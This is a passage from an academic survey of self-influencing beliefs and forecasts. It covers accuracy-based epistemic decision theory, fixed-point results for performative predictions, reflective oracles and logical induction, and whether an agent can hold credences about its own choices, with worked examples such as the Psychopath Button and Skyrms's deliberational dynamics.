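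The result also depends on giving every proposition equal weight. Suppose one scores C₀ to C₁₀ and the 2,048 complete descriptions together and adds up the losses. The total is 1 + 2 = 3 for taking the bribe and 2.5 + 0.999, or about 3.5, for refusing, so taking the bribe is again better. Joyce and Weatherson would reject this list, because they think one should score either a full set of complete descriptions or every proposition that can be built from them. But they objected that Greaves ignored some of Emily's inaccuracy, and this list includes all the inaccuracy that the complete descriptions capture, only giving the simple propositions extra weight. Someone might reasonably care more about whether a particular child is outside than about an arbitrary disjunction of a thousand descriptions. Joyce and Weatherson regard that preference as practical and not epistemic, so a defender of the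 bribe would have to argue that some truths matter more than others from a purely epistemic point of view.

### Separate propositions

Joyce and Weatherson argue that the bribe is a bad bargain, whereas Berker objects to Emily making any such trade. In a passage from 2013 that Joyce and Weatherson quote, he claims that the epistemic status of a belief in one proposition doesn't depend on whether holding it promotes true beliefs about other propositions. He calls this the separateness of propositions, by analogy with the complaint that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons when they harm one person to benefit several others.

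Joyce and Weatherson think this principle is too strong, and use Bojan again to show why. He now has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain next week and 0.4 that it won't. Ankita points out that his average Brier loss is sure to be (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26, and that it would be 0.25 if he had credence 0.5 in each. This is a small-scale version of Joyce's 1998 argument for coherence. But if Bojan follows her advice, his credence in whichever proposition is false will get worse, rising from 0.4 to 0.5. Berker's principle allows him to refuse to make one credence worse for the sake of the total. He may refuse even though nobody can yet tell which credence would get worse, since in ethics it is no better to harm whoever fits a description than to harm a named person.

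Joyce and Weatherson conclude that the principle is false, because Bojan ought to take the advice. They also suspect that every argument for probabilism would fail if the principle were true, since these arguments all appeal to defects in a set of credences taken as a whole. A follower of Berker could respond by giving up the accuracy argument for coherence. Someone who already rejects trade-offs between propositions may not regard this as much of a loss.

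One could also adopt a narrower principle that forbids only sacrificing the accuracy of one credence in order to change the facts that other credences are about. This would forbid Emily's trade and allow Bojan's, because Emily's credence in C₀ affects what the other children do, whereas Bojan's credences don't affect the weather. Its verdict on Imps matches Konek and Levinstein's. If Emily takes the chances as given, her expected Brier loss is a sum of eleven separate terms, and she minimizes each by matching that credence to the chance of its proposition, so she doesn't have to make one credence less accurate to improve another. She faces that trade-off only if she counts her influence on the children when evaluating her credences.

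### A problem about ordinary rain

Caie calls the causal theory "credal consequentialism." His objection to it applies even to someone whose only opinions are about whether it is raining, so it doesn't depend on bribes.

To work out the causal expected accuracy of having credence 0.7 in rain, this person has to consider how accurate that credence would be if she adopted it. Whether it is in fact raining doesn't settle this. In most worlds where it is raining, it would still be raining if she had credence 0.7. But there are also strange worlds where it is raining and wouldn't be if she had that credence. Her opinions don't distinguish the strange worlds from the normal ones, so for her, credence 0.7 has no causal expected accuracy. The same is true of infinitely many other credences. (One exception is having credence 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, which is equally accurate in either weather.)

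Giving her more opinions doesn't solve the problem. A full hypothesis about dependence specifies how accurate each credal state would be if she adopted it. If n credal states could each have at least two levels of accuracy, there are at least 2ⁿ hypotheses. If she formed opinions about these hypotheses, there would be new credal states to consider, and still more hypotheses about those.

Caie next asks what a causal theorist should say when infinitely many options have no expected value. Prohibiting them all would be arbitrary, because nothing shows that the remaining options are better. The best alternative he finds is to permit an option if there is some way of filling in the missing values on which it would be permissible. But when infinitely many values are missing, one can fill them in so that for every option there is a better one. Caie argues that all the options are then permissible,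 since otherwise a person who had made no mistake would have no rational choice. It follows that every credence in rain is permissible, whatever the person's evidence. A causal theorist who rejects this way of filling in the missing values has to treat every credence as impermissible or hold that none can be assessed.

The obvious reply is that people are certain their opinions don't affect the weather, so they can ignore the strange worlds. Caie accepts that such certainty would restore the missing values, but it has to exclude infinitely many possibilities that nobody can rule out in advance of experience. For rain, this seems a modest requirement. It is odder that a person's credence in rain should need any support from her views about what would happen if she had a different credence. Emily is unusual in this respect because, in the story, she knows the children's rule.

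Konek and Levinstein's ranking of credal states avoids Caie's problem, as does any ranking with Savage's weights. Joyce and Weatherson also decline to defend the causal theory. They favor the rule that one should have, right now, the credences that best track the truth, which treats accuracy as a property of credences rather than an effect of them. If this means judging Emily's credences against the current facts, they hardly need their calculation to reject the bribe. The child is there, so with the facts held fixed, credence 1 in C₀ is more accurate than credence 0, however many other propositions one counts.

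## Is there always a forecast that remains correct once it is made?

In Greaves's cases, the chance of an event depends on the agent's credence x. For example, the chance is x for Bob's jump and 1 − x for Alice's promotion. An influence function f describes this dependence by giving the probability f(p) of an event once someone has reported or believed p. A forecast p remains correct once it is made if f(p) = p, which means that p is a fixed point of f.

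Fixed points are where the graph of f(p), the probability that results from reporting p, meets the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If a forecast has no influence, the graph is a horizontal line that crosses the diagonal at the event's true probability. Alice's graph slopes downwards and crosses at 1/2. Bob's graph is the diagonal, so any credence he has is correct.

In *Rational Feedback*, Reaber argues that someone who knows both f and their own credence is rational only if that credence is a fixed point of f. This follows from David Lewis's Principal Principle, which requires people to match their credences to the chances they know.

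### Two fixed-point theorems

If f is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps, it has at least one fixed point. The graph must be on or above the diagonal at p = 0, because no probability is below 0, and on or below it at p = 1, because no probability is above 1. A graph without jumps can't go from one side of the diagonal to the other without touching it.

This is the simplest case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts with more than two possible outcomes. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts form a triangle, and any continuous function from the triangle to itself leaves at least one point where it was. The theorem requires the set of forecasts to be bounded. If a price with no upper limit always ended up one dollar above the published forecast, f would be continuous but no forecast would be correct.

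A theorem of Stefan Banach's adds uniqueness when the influence is damped. Suppose there is a number L below 1 such that, for any two reports p and q,

|f(p) − f(q)| ≤ L · |p − q|.

Then there is exactly one fixed point. If p and q were two different fixed points, f(p) and f(q) would be as far apart as p and q, which the inequality forbids. The forecaster can find the fixed point by repeatedly using the probability that one report produces as the next report, since each round multiplies the remaining error by at most L. If Alice's chance of promotion is 1 − x/2, where x is the report, then L is 1/2, and reports starting from 0.2 go to 0.9, 0.55, 0.725, 0.6375 and on towards 2/3. If her chance is 1 − x, then L is 1, and reports starting from 0.2 alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever.

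### Can an election forecast be correct in public?

Social scientists used to doubt that correct public forecasts were possible. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the doubt to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. A forecaster can try to allow for the public's reaction, but the public will then react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end.

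Two papers from 1954 answered this question with Brouwer's theorem. Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where a forecast may help the leader (a bandwagon effect) or the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect). Suppose a candidate would get 52 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and loses a fifth of a point for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50. A published forecast of 52 would be wrong, since the candidate would then get 51.6, but a forecast of 51.67 would be correct because the underdog effect then lowers the candidate's vote by a third of a point.

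Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani considered the price of a commodity. Suppliers decide how much to produce based on the price they expect, which depends on the published forecast P, so the actual price is a function R(P). If R is continuous and bounded, some forecast P satisfies R(P) = P and so remains correct after it is published. They concluded that the main difficulties in predicting social events are those of private prediction, where nobody hears the forecast.

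The theorem shows only that a correct forecast exists. In *Reflexive Prediction*, their 1965 reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, Grunberg and Modigliani complained that he had misunderstood this. Their proof does not require that a forecaster who keeps revising will eventually reach that forecast, and in Alice's case, where the chance is 1 − x, repeated revision never reaches it.

To find the correct forecast, the forecaster has to know f, including how much people will believe the forecast. If voters in the election example reacted only half as strongly, the correct forecast would be 51.82 instead of 51.67, a small difference because the influence is weak. But Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters might never learn which forecast is correct, even if there is one.

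Palacio-Vera's model drops the assumption that forecasters know how far people will believe them, and divides people into two types. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers choosing the emptier of two roads. "Trackers" do the same as others, like depositors deciding whether to leave their money in a bank. If hermits partly correct their expectations after each mistake, their behavior settles at a level that doesn't depend on the forecast, so a forecaster only has to predict that level. Among trackers, any forecast that everyone believes comes true, so the difficulty is getting people to believe it. Palacio-Vera imagines a forecaster who announces 7/8, knowing that the result will be half the announced figure. The forecaster's private prediction of 7/16 is then correct, although the public forecast is false. The only correct public forecast under this rule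 is 0, which is unlikely to be useful.

Other critics attacked the use of continuity. The physicist John Barrow objected in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". Votes are discrete, but if each of a million voters has a different threshold for reacting to the forecast, the result changes by one vote at a time, so some forecast is within one vote of being correct. Probabilities can also vary continuously even when the choices behind them are discrete. The objection is strong only when many people react at the same threshold.

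*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) argues that the burden of Simon's proof is "protosociological" rather than mathematical. This seems right at least about the continuity premise, since no theorem about functions can show that voters react smoothly to forecasts. The premise can also fail in a standard economic model. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied exchange under uncertainty and found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

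### Three correct forecasts of a bank run

For the newspaper's forecast of a bank run, Oesterheld and colleagues use the influence function

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points. If the newspaper reports 0.1, few readers withdraw their money and the probability of a run is 0.1. If it reports 0.9, many do and the probability is 0.9.

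Suppose the forecaster starts somewhere else and repeatedly replaces the forecast with the probability it would produce:

| First forecast | After 1 revision | After 5 revisions | After 10 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.476 | 0.317 | 0.116 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.718 | 0.803 | 0.880 |

Repeated revision leads to 0.1 from any starting point below 0.6, and to 0.9 from any starting point above it. This happens because, near a fixed point, each revision multiplies the forecast's distance from that point by roughly the slope of f there. The slope is 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, so the distance shrinks near those points, but it is 1.225 at 0.6, so the distance grows.

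The forecaster need not publish the intermediate forecasts. The forum post *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a hypothetical prediction system that works out what would happen if it forecast X, replaces X with the result, and repeats this until the forecast matches the result. This search method would almost never lead the system to report 0.6, even though 0.6 is a correct forecast. A forecaster who noticed that f(0.5) is below 0.5 and f(0.7) is above 0.7 could find 0.6 by repeatedly halving the interval between them. A small error in the published number would also do little harm, since a report of 0.61 gives a probability of 0.612.

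Correctness can't choose among the three forecasts, because all of them are exactly correct. Imagine many identical banks, some with a forecast of 0.1 and others with a forecast of 0.9. About 10 per cent of the first group would suffer runs and about 90 per cent of the second, so the forecaster's record would be perfect in both groups. The depositors would still have good reason to prefer the first forecast. (Whether a scoring rule favors one of them is a separate question, which depends on how the rule rewards certainty.)

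Reaber looks for a rule of rationality that would choose between the fixed points. The standard Bayesian answer is to adopt whichever one you reach by conditionalizing on the evidence, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't already know which one that is. Another rule could require the fixed point nearest to 1/2, or the one furthest from it. For the bank, the first rule selects 0.6, but the second doesn't settle the choice because 0.1 and 0.9 are equally far from 1/2. Reaber also worries that such rules would conflict with learning from experience, for example if cases like this one had always ended at a fixed point that the rule rejects. Someone who wants a particular result can choose on that basis. For example, an honest blogger who supports a candidate could publish the highest correct forecast of the candidate's vote share, though accuracy gives no reason to prefer it to the other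 correct forecasts.

Which credence is correct can also depend on what you will believe later. In another of Reaber's examples, a mind reader measures your credence twice, as x and then y, and sets the chance of the event to |x − y|. If you plan to keep the same credence throughout, only 0 is correct. But if your first credence was 0, the chance is |0 − y| = y, so any second credence is correct. If you expect to end up at 0.3, 0 is the wrong credence to start with, even though f is continuous.

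### Forecasts that defeat themselves

When f has a jump, its graph can get from one side of the diagonal to the other without touching it. Boeken and colleagues give an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policymakers introduce social distancing if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above 1/2. The outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it, so f(p) is 1 if p is at most 1/2 and 0 if p is higher. Every forecast is wrong by at least 1/2, and no information about the policymakers or the virus can change that. Caie's 2013 case has the same structure, with Alice's boss in the role of the policymakers. Forecasting the outbreak separately for each policy avoids the problem in the pandemic example.

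Thresholds like this are common. Perdomo mentions school counselors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probability of success falls below a fixed number.

Smoothing out the jump restores a fixed point but may not make it useful. Suppose the probability of an outbreak falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 0.49 to 0.51. A forecast of exactly 0.5 is then correct, but a forecast of 0.501 gives a probability of 0.45. To be close to correct, the forecaster would have to know the threshold and report the forecast to within a small fraction of a percentage point.

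Sentences about their own probability, like the ones Caie discusses, can also produce a jump. Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, uses a sentence L equivalent to "the rational credence in L is 0". L is true if that credence is 0 and false otherwise, so the influence function is f(0) = 1 and f(p) = 0 for every other p. This function has no fixed point.

The paradox needs only a weak principle about rational belief: for any claim A, the rational credence in "A, and the rational credence in A is 0" is 0. Schechter then reasons as follows:

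1. By the principle, the rational credence in "L, and the rational credence in L is 0" is 0.
2. The second half of that conjunction is equivalent to L, so the whole conjunction is equivalent to "L and L", and therefore to L. The rational credence in L is therefore 0.
3. But L is equivalent to the claim that its rational credence is 0, so this proves L.
4. A proven sentence doesn't have a rational credence of 0, which is a contradiction.

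The argument doesn't use proof by contradiction or the assumption that every sentence is either true or false, which are often blamed for the liar paradox. One can deny that L has any rational credence, but then some apparently meaningful sentences have none. One can follow Alfred Tarski's treatment of truth and use a hierarchy of rational credences, where credences at each level can't apply to sentences about that level. Or one can reject the principle the argument relies on, which Schechter thinks would mean giving up principles that tie rational credences to beliefs about what is rational.

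### Randomized and imprecise forecasts

A forecaster can get around a jump by randomizing the report. In the outbreak example, suppose the forecaster reports 0.50 with probability 0.505 and 0.51 otherwise. An outbreak follows every report of 0.50 and no report of 0.51, so outbreaks happen about 50.5 per cent of the time. The average report is also about 0.505. The forecasts are therefore correct on average, though anyone who can tell the two reports apart can predict the outcome with certainty.

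Perdomo proves that something like this is always possible, even when f is discontinuous. The forecaster chooses a list of tests, each a weighted sum of the past errors y − p, with weights that depend on the report and on other information about the case. After n observations, the forecaster can construct a randomized predictor whose average error on every test shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The forecaster doesn't have to know f, which partly answers the complaint that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know too much.

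One algorithm that does this, called K29, keeps a record S(p) of past errors, with more weight on those from reports similar to p. If S(p) is positive, reports near p have tended to be too low. The algorithm reports a p at which S(p) is zero, or an endpoint if there is no such p. S is continuous because the forecaster chooses a continuous measure of similarity, so it can't change sign without crossing zero. This is the same argument as before, applied to the forecaster's records instead of the public's reactions. The final predictor picks at random one of the rules used along the way.

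The result concerns averages over many cases, so it is little help to someone predicting a single election. It also doesn't guarantee that the forecasts are informative. In Perdomo's example, the event's probability is p + 0.01 if the report p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. Mixing reports of 0.5 and a number just above it can pass every continuous test to within any margin, however small, but has an expected squared error of about 0.25. Always reporting 0 would make both the event's probability and the expected squared error 0.01.

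A second approach makes an agent's knowledge of its own credence slightly imprecise. Reaber concludes that cases without a fixed point create true dilemmas only for highly idealized agents, who know their own credences perfectly. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues showed that the imprecision can be arbitrarily small. Their system assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities. If it gives a sentence a probability strictly between a and b, it is certain that the probability is between a and b, however close together they are, but it need not be certain of the exact value.

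The sentence "the probability of this sentence is below 0.5" must have probability exactly 0.5. If its probability were below 0.5, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of the sentence. If its probability were above 0.5, the system would be certain that the sentence was false. The system can be certain that the probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but it assigns probability 0.5 to the claim that it is below 0.5. This keeps the probabilities coherent but doesn't make them accurate. For example, a boss who could read Alice's exact credence of 0.5 would still refuse to promote her.

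In work on reflective oracles (2015), Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano use randomness to make the probability accurate as well. A reflective oracle answers questions about whether a program will output 1 with more than a given probability, even if the program can consult the oracle. When the true probability exactly equals the given one, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2.

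*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, treats probabilities as prices in a market that no efficient trading strategy can exploit indefinitely. The strategies must respond continuously to prices, so the paper can use Brouwer's theorem to find prices each day. If each day's sentence states "the price of this sentence today is below 0.8", the prices of these sentences converge to 0.8. The paper compares this to a friend with a brain scanner who asks how confident you are that, at ten tomorrow morning, your confidence in this same claim will be below 80 per cent. Confidence well below 80 per cent would make the claim true and confidence well above would make it false, so you are pushed so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell which way the scanner will read.

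## Can an agent hold credences about its own choice?

An agent deciding what to do can also try to predict its own decision. Let x be its credence that it will perform a certain act. This credence differs from a credence in rain in two ways. First, changing x can change what the agent does. For example, someone who expects to refuse an invitation may stop planning for the party. Second, if the act is evidence about the states, changing x also changes the agent's credences in the states.

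Newcomb's problem shows the second effect, which Fusco and others call decision dependence. The agent is 99 per cent confident that the predictor was right, whichever act it chooses. If x is its credence that it will take one box, its credence that the million is there is 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x), or 0.01 + 0.98x. As the agent becomes more confident that it will take both boxes, it becomes less confident that the million is there. This doesn't change the causal verdict, because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more at every value of x. In other problems the better act depends on x, so it matters whether an agent can have a credence about its own choice.

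### The betting argument

The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn hold that an agent should not assign probabilities to the options it is choosing between. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. He allows people to have credences about what others will do, and about their own choices at other times.

Their main argument starts from the idea that a credence is a betting rate. If you would pay up to $7 for a bet that returns $10 if it rains, your credence in rain is 0.7. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs Spohn's case that this measurement fails for one's own acts. Suppose an agent values act B at 4 more than act A. If a bet costs 10 and returns 15 if the agent does A, the net gain of 5 is more than 4, so the agent should take the bet and do A. If the bet instead costs 4 and returns 6, the net gain of 2 is less than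 4, so the agent should decline it and do B. The agent accepts one bet and rejects the other even though the price is two thirds of the prize in both. Its choices depend on the size of the gain, so they don't reveal a betting rate for A.

Levi argues that an agent that prefers act A to act B would have to have a betting rate of 1 on A. It can bet on A and then do A, so it should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize. If betting rates are credences, the agent is certain that it will do A. Levi also holds that an act isn't a real option for someone who is certain of not doing it. The agent therefore has only one option, and the rules of rational choice can't exclude any alternatives.

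Rabinowicz objects that being willing to do two things together doesn't mean being willing to do either alone. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but won't accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Similarly, an agent that doubts it will do A has reason to refuse an expensive bet on A. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that the agent controls both the bet and the act, so this doubt cannot arise. If it can, the agent is predicting instead of deliberating.

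Levi's reply is convincing about bets, and Rabinowicz accepts that agents have no betting rates for their current options. He concludes that credences aren't always betting rates. Offering an agent a bet on A gives them a new reason to do A, which changes the credence the bet was supposed to measure. Joyce similarly responds that the difficulty of measuring credences about one's own acts doesn't make them incoherent.

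### How much is left to disagree about?

Levi (2007) says that having credences about one's options isn't incoherent in itself, but he calls them a useless epiphenomenon because they can't serve as betting rates in deliberation. Joyce also describes them as a kind of epiphenomenon, in a passage quoted in Liu and Price's *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019). He agrees that "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always bad reasoning. But he thinks that beliefs about one's decisions help to cause one's acts, and that we can't explain what it is to control an act without mentioning these beliefs.

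Liu and Price argue that much of this dispute is about words. Joyce treats a growing intention to do A as a growing belief that one will do it. Frank Ramsey, who developed the betting account of credence in the 1920s, would count it as an intention and not a belief. Both views allow an agent to disregard its past record when deciding, so a person who has always ordered coffee can still order tea.

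Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, thinks the question matters more, because lacking credences about one's own choices would undermine standard principles of probability. *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes his example of choosing between Italy and Iraq for a holiday, when his wife will worry if and only if he chooses Iraq. If he can't have a credence that he will go to Iraq, he can't have one that she will worry. His credences would also disappear when he began to deliberate and reappear when he finished, without his learning anything that could explain either change by conditionalization.

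Liu and Price compare a deliberating agent to a detective who has found new evidence and hasn't yet worked out what it shows. Her old credence is out of date, and she hasn't formed a new one. The comparison makes temporary gaps in an agent's credences seem less strange, but the detective has a gap because she has learned something, while someone who starts choosing a holiday may have learned nothing.

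Spohn also argues that credences about acts serve no purpose, since the agent chooses the act it likes best. Rabinowicz answers that they can save effort, because an agent needn't spend long considering an unattractive option that it is unlikely to choose. He also thinks they explain why some decisions are unstable. The Psychopath Button, discussed below, is an example.

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova states the thesis as a rule against considering predictions about one's own choice while deliberating. An agent could follow that rule and still have credences about its choice.

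### Believing what one will make true

Past evidence may not settle what a deliberating agent should believe about its choice. David Velleman argues that agents have "epistemic freedom". On his view, if believing that you will do A would make it true, and believing that you won't would make that true, you may believe either, because adopting either belief gives you the evidence for it.

Joyce uses this idea to describe deliberation. As the agent comes to see A as the better option, it becomes more confident that it will decide on A, and it has decided once it is certain. Becoming more confident of something because it looks attractive is usually wishful thinking, but here the extra confidence makes the decision more likely, so the evidence for the belief grows along with the confidence.

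Velleman's condition is demanding. Bob meets it in Leap, where he is free to be certain that he will clear the chasm or certain that he will fall. Alice doesn't meet it, because being certain that she will be promoted would prevent the promotion. A belief may fail to make itself true even when it is about one's own act, because someone who becomes confident of doing A may take that confidence as evidence that A is a mistake, and decide against it.

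### The Psychopath Button

In Andy Egan's example, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live in a world with them than die. He is also fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. Pressing it wouldn't make him a psychopath. Here is one way to put numbers on his preferences:

| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
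|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Do not press | 0 | 0 |

Suppose his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.91 given that he presses and 0.01 given that he doesn't. If x is his credence that he will press, his overall credence s that he is a psychopath is

s = 0.91x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.01 + 0.9x.

The causal theory holds s fixed when it compares the two acts, so

U(press) = −90s + 10(1 − s) = 10 − 100s = 9 − 90x.

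Not pressing has a utility of 0. If Paul begins with x = 0.02, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.028 and pressing has an expected utility of 7.2, so he should press according to the causal theory. But once he is certain that he will press, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.91, and pressing has an expected utility of −81. If he then becomes certain that he won't press, the expected utility of pressing rises to 9.

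Most people think Paul shouldn't press. The evidential theory also implies this, since V(press) is −81 from the start. Egan presented the case as a counterexample to the causal theory, which appears to imply that Paul should press, even though he will regard pressing as terrible as soon as he has chosen it.

Rabinowicz notes that the Levi–Spohn thesis extends to every event whose probability depends on the agent's current act, which creates a different problem for causal theorists who accept it. If Paul had a credence s that he is a psychopath, his credence that he will press would have to be (s − 0.01)/0.9. So if he can't have a credence about pressing, he can't have one about being a psychopath, and he can't use the causal theory to decide what to do. To use the evidential theory, he needs only his credences given each act, which Rabinowicz thinks he could have without a credence in the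 act itself.

### Ratifiable choices

In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Richard Jeffrey proposed a test that screens out choices like this. An act is ratifiable if it looks at least as good as every alternative under the credences the agent would have after finally deciding on it. The test requires a gap between deciding and acting, so that the agent can consider deciding on one act and then doing another.

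Jeffrey hoped the ratifiability test would let an evidential decision theorist take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An agent who has made a final decision to take one box has credence 0.99 that the million is there. Given that credence, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $991,000 for taking both, so taking one box is not ratifiable. Given a final decision to take both, the expected payoffs are $10,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so taking both is ratifiable.

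These figures assume that once the decision is known, the act gives no further evidence about whether the opaque box contains the million. This assumption fails if the predictor can also foresee last-minute slips. With such a predictor, if an agent decided on one box but took both by accident, the opaque box would probably be empty. The evidential calculation would then favor taking one box again, even after the decision.

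In Paul's case, neither act is ratifiable. Given that he decides to press, not pressing is better by 81, and given that he decides not to press, pressing is better by 9. A rule that allows only ratifiable acts would therefore forbid both.

### Revising until nothing changes

In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), Brian Skyrms treats choosing as a process. The agent calculates the expected utility of each act and becomes more confident that it will do the better ones. This changes its credences in the states, so it calculates again. It stops at an equilibrium, where the calculation gives it no reason to change its credences about its acts.

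One of Skyrms's revision rules comes from John Nash's work on games:

1. Average the expected utilities of the acts, weighting each by the credence that one will do it.
2. Let g(A) be the amount by which U(A) exceeds this average, or zero if it doesn't.
3. Change the credence in each act A from c(A) to [k · c(A) + g(A)] / [k + G], where G is the sum of all the g's.

The number k measures caution, and a higher k means smaller steps. Suppose Paul starts with credence 0.02 that he will press, and k is 100. The average expected utility is 0.02 × 7.2 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.144. Pressing exceeds it by 7.056, and not pressing falls short of it. Paul's new credence that he will press is (2 + 7.056)/(100 + 7.056), or about 0.085. The rule then gives:

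| Revisions | Credence that he will press | Credence that he is a psychopath | U(press) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 7.20 |
| 1 | 0.085 | 0.086 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.09 |

The credences approach 0.1, where both acts have an expected utility of 0. A less cautious Paul might overshoot, and with k = 10 his credence that he will press would jump to 0.43 before falling back towards 0.1. The rule is continuous, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that it has an equilibrium, though not that every agent will reach one.

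On this view, Egan's objection assumes that Paul stops deliberating too early. The causal theory favors pressing at x = 0.02, but Paul hasn't yet considered what he can learn about himself from his growing inclination to press. Frank Arntzenius defended a related theory in 2008, on the principle that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting a decision. In his theory, deliberation can end in a mixed decision, in which the agent has intermediate credences about what it will do.

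At equilibrium, though, Paul is indifferent between pressing and not pressing, while the common intuition is that pressing is wrong. If many people like Paul end up at this equilibrium and press 10 per cent of the time, the pressers average −81 and the whole group averages −8.1, while people who never press get 0. A causal decision theorist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that those who died were already psychopaths and that the others could have gained 10 by pressing. That reply is harder to accept here because pressing doesn't dominate not pressing.

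Skyrms's theory does handle some cases better than a strict rule of ratifiability. Suppose a perfect predictor has set the following payoffs:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do A | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Do B | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Do C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

C is the only ratifiable act. An agent that has decided on A would rather do B, and vice versa. But choosing C yields 1, while choosing A or B yields 9. If an agent starts with equal credences in the three acts, A and B each have an expected utility of 6.33, and C has 0.33. Under Nash's rule, the agent's credence that it will do C falls towards zero, and its credence ends up divided between A and B.

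The decision still depends on the agent's initial credences. If the agent begins more than about 90.5 per cent confident that it will do C, with the rest split equally, C has the highest expected utility and deliberation leads to C. Two agents with the same preferences and the same beliefs about the predictor can therefore reach different decisions if they begin with different expectations about themselves. Joyce's principle that an agent may disregard its past record makes this problem worse, because an agent that does so has no obvious basis for its initial credences.

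### Arrogance

Greaves's Arrogance case applies these ideas to belief. Someone is wondering whether they are arrogant. The answer is already settled, so their belief won't affect it. But believing that they aren't arrogant is evidence that they are. The probability that they are arrogant, given that they have credence x that they are, is 1 − x.

Alice's chance of promotion was also 1 − x, but her credence influenced her boss, whereas in Arrogance the credence is only evidence of whether the person is arrogant. The evidential theory recommends 1/2 in both cases. The causal theory holds fixed the person's present credence s that they are arrogant, and by strict propriety the credence with the highest expected score is s. If s is 0.2, the causal theory recommends adopting credence 0.2, but adopting it is evidence that it is inaccurate, because the probability that they are arrogant is then 0.8.

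A deliberational theorist asks the person to take this evidence into account. Let e be the average credence they expect to end up with. Their credence that they are arrogant is then 1 − e, so the option that looks best to them is also 1 − e. If they immediately became certain that they would adopt that option, e would alternate forever, as in Alice's case. Suppose instead that at each step they take a quarter of their credence about which option they will adopt and move it to the one that now looks best. The new value of e is then 0.75e + 0.25(1 − e) = 0.25 + 0.5e.

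| Revisions | Average credence expected (e) | Option that looks best (1 − e) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 0.4625 | 0.5375 |

Both columns approach 1/2, which is the only equilibrium. Unlike Paul's equilibrium, it isn't mixed. With a strictly proper score, exactly one option looks best at any time, so at equilibrium the person must be certain of adopting that option. The option x must then satisfy x = 1 − x, which gives x = 1/2.

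The deliberational and evidential answers agree here because the case is symmetrical. If the probability of arrogance were 1 − x/2, as in the variant of Promotion, deliberation would settle at 2/3, the credence that equals the resulting probability, and the evidential theory would recommend 5/8. The deliberational answer seems better, since a person with credence 5/8 would know that their probability of being arrogant was 11/16.

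In Embezzlement, deliberation leads Charlie to be certain of her colleague's guilt and to have credence 1/2 in each of the other claims, which fits her evidence. Deliberation doesn't help with Imps, where Emily's belief causes the children's response, so the bribe still looks attractive at the end of deliberation.

### Ratifying a credence

Joyce brought ratifiability into the debate about accuracy in 2018. To test a credence, one supposes that one has it, holds fixed the facts under that supposition, and checks whether another credence would be more accurate. In Arrogance and Promotion, only a credence of 1/2 passes. In Imps, the test rules out the bribe, because if Emily took it, she could see that other credences would be more accurate than her own.

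This gives the same verdicts as Konek and Levinstein's requirement that people defer to the chances they know. It also has a similar weakness, since it rules out the bribe only if Emily keeps using her evidence about the child after accepting the bribe.

The test also has the same difficulties as ratifiable acts. It allows Bob every credence in Leap, and it allows Alice no precise credence in Caie's version of her case. Paul could at least settle on a mixed decision, because he can remain unsure whether he will press until he acts. Mixing doesn't help Alice, because even if she chose her credence at random, she would end up with a particular one, and if she knew what it was, she would know whether she was going to be promoted.

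## What does a proper scoring rule reward when the forecast moves the outcome?

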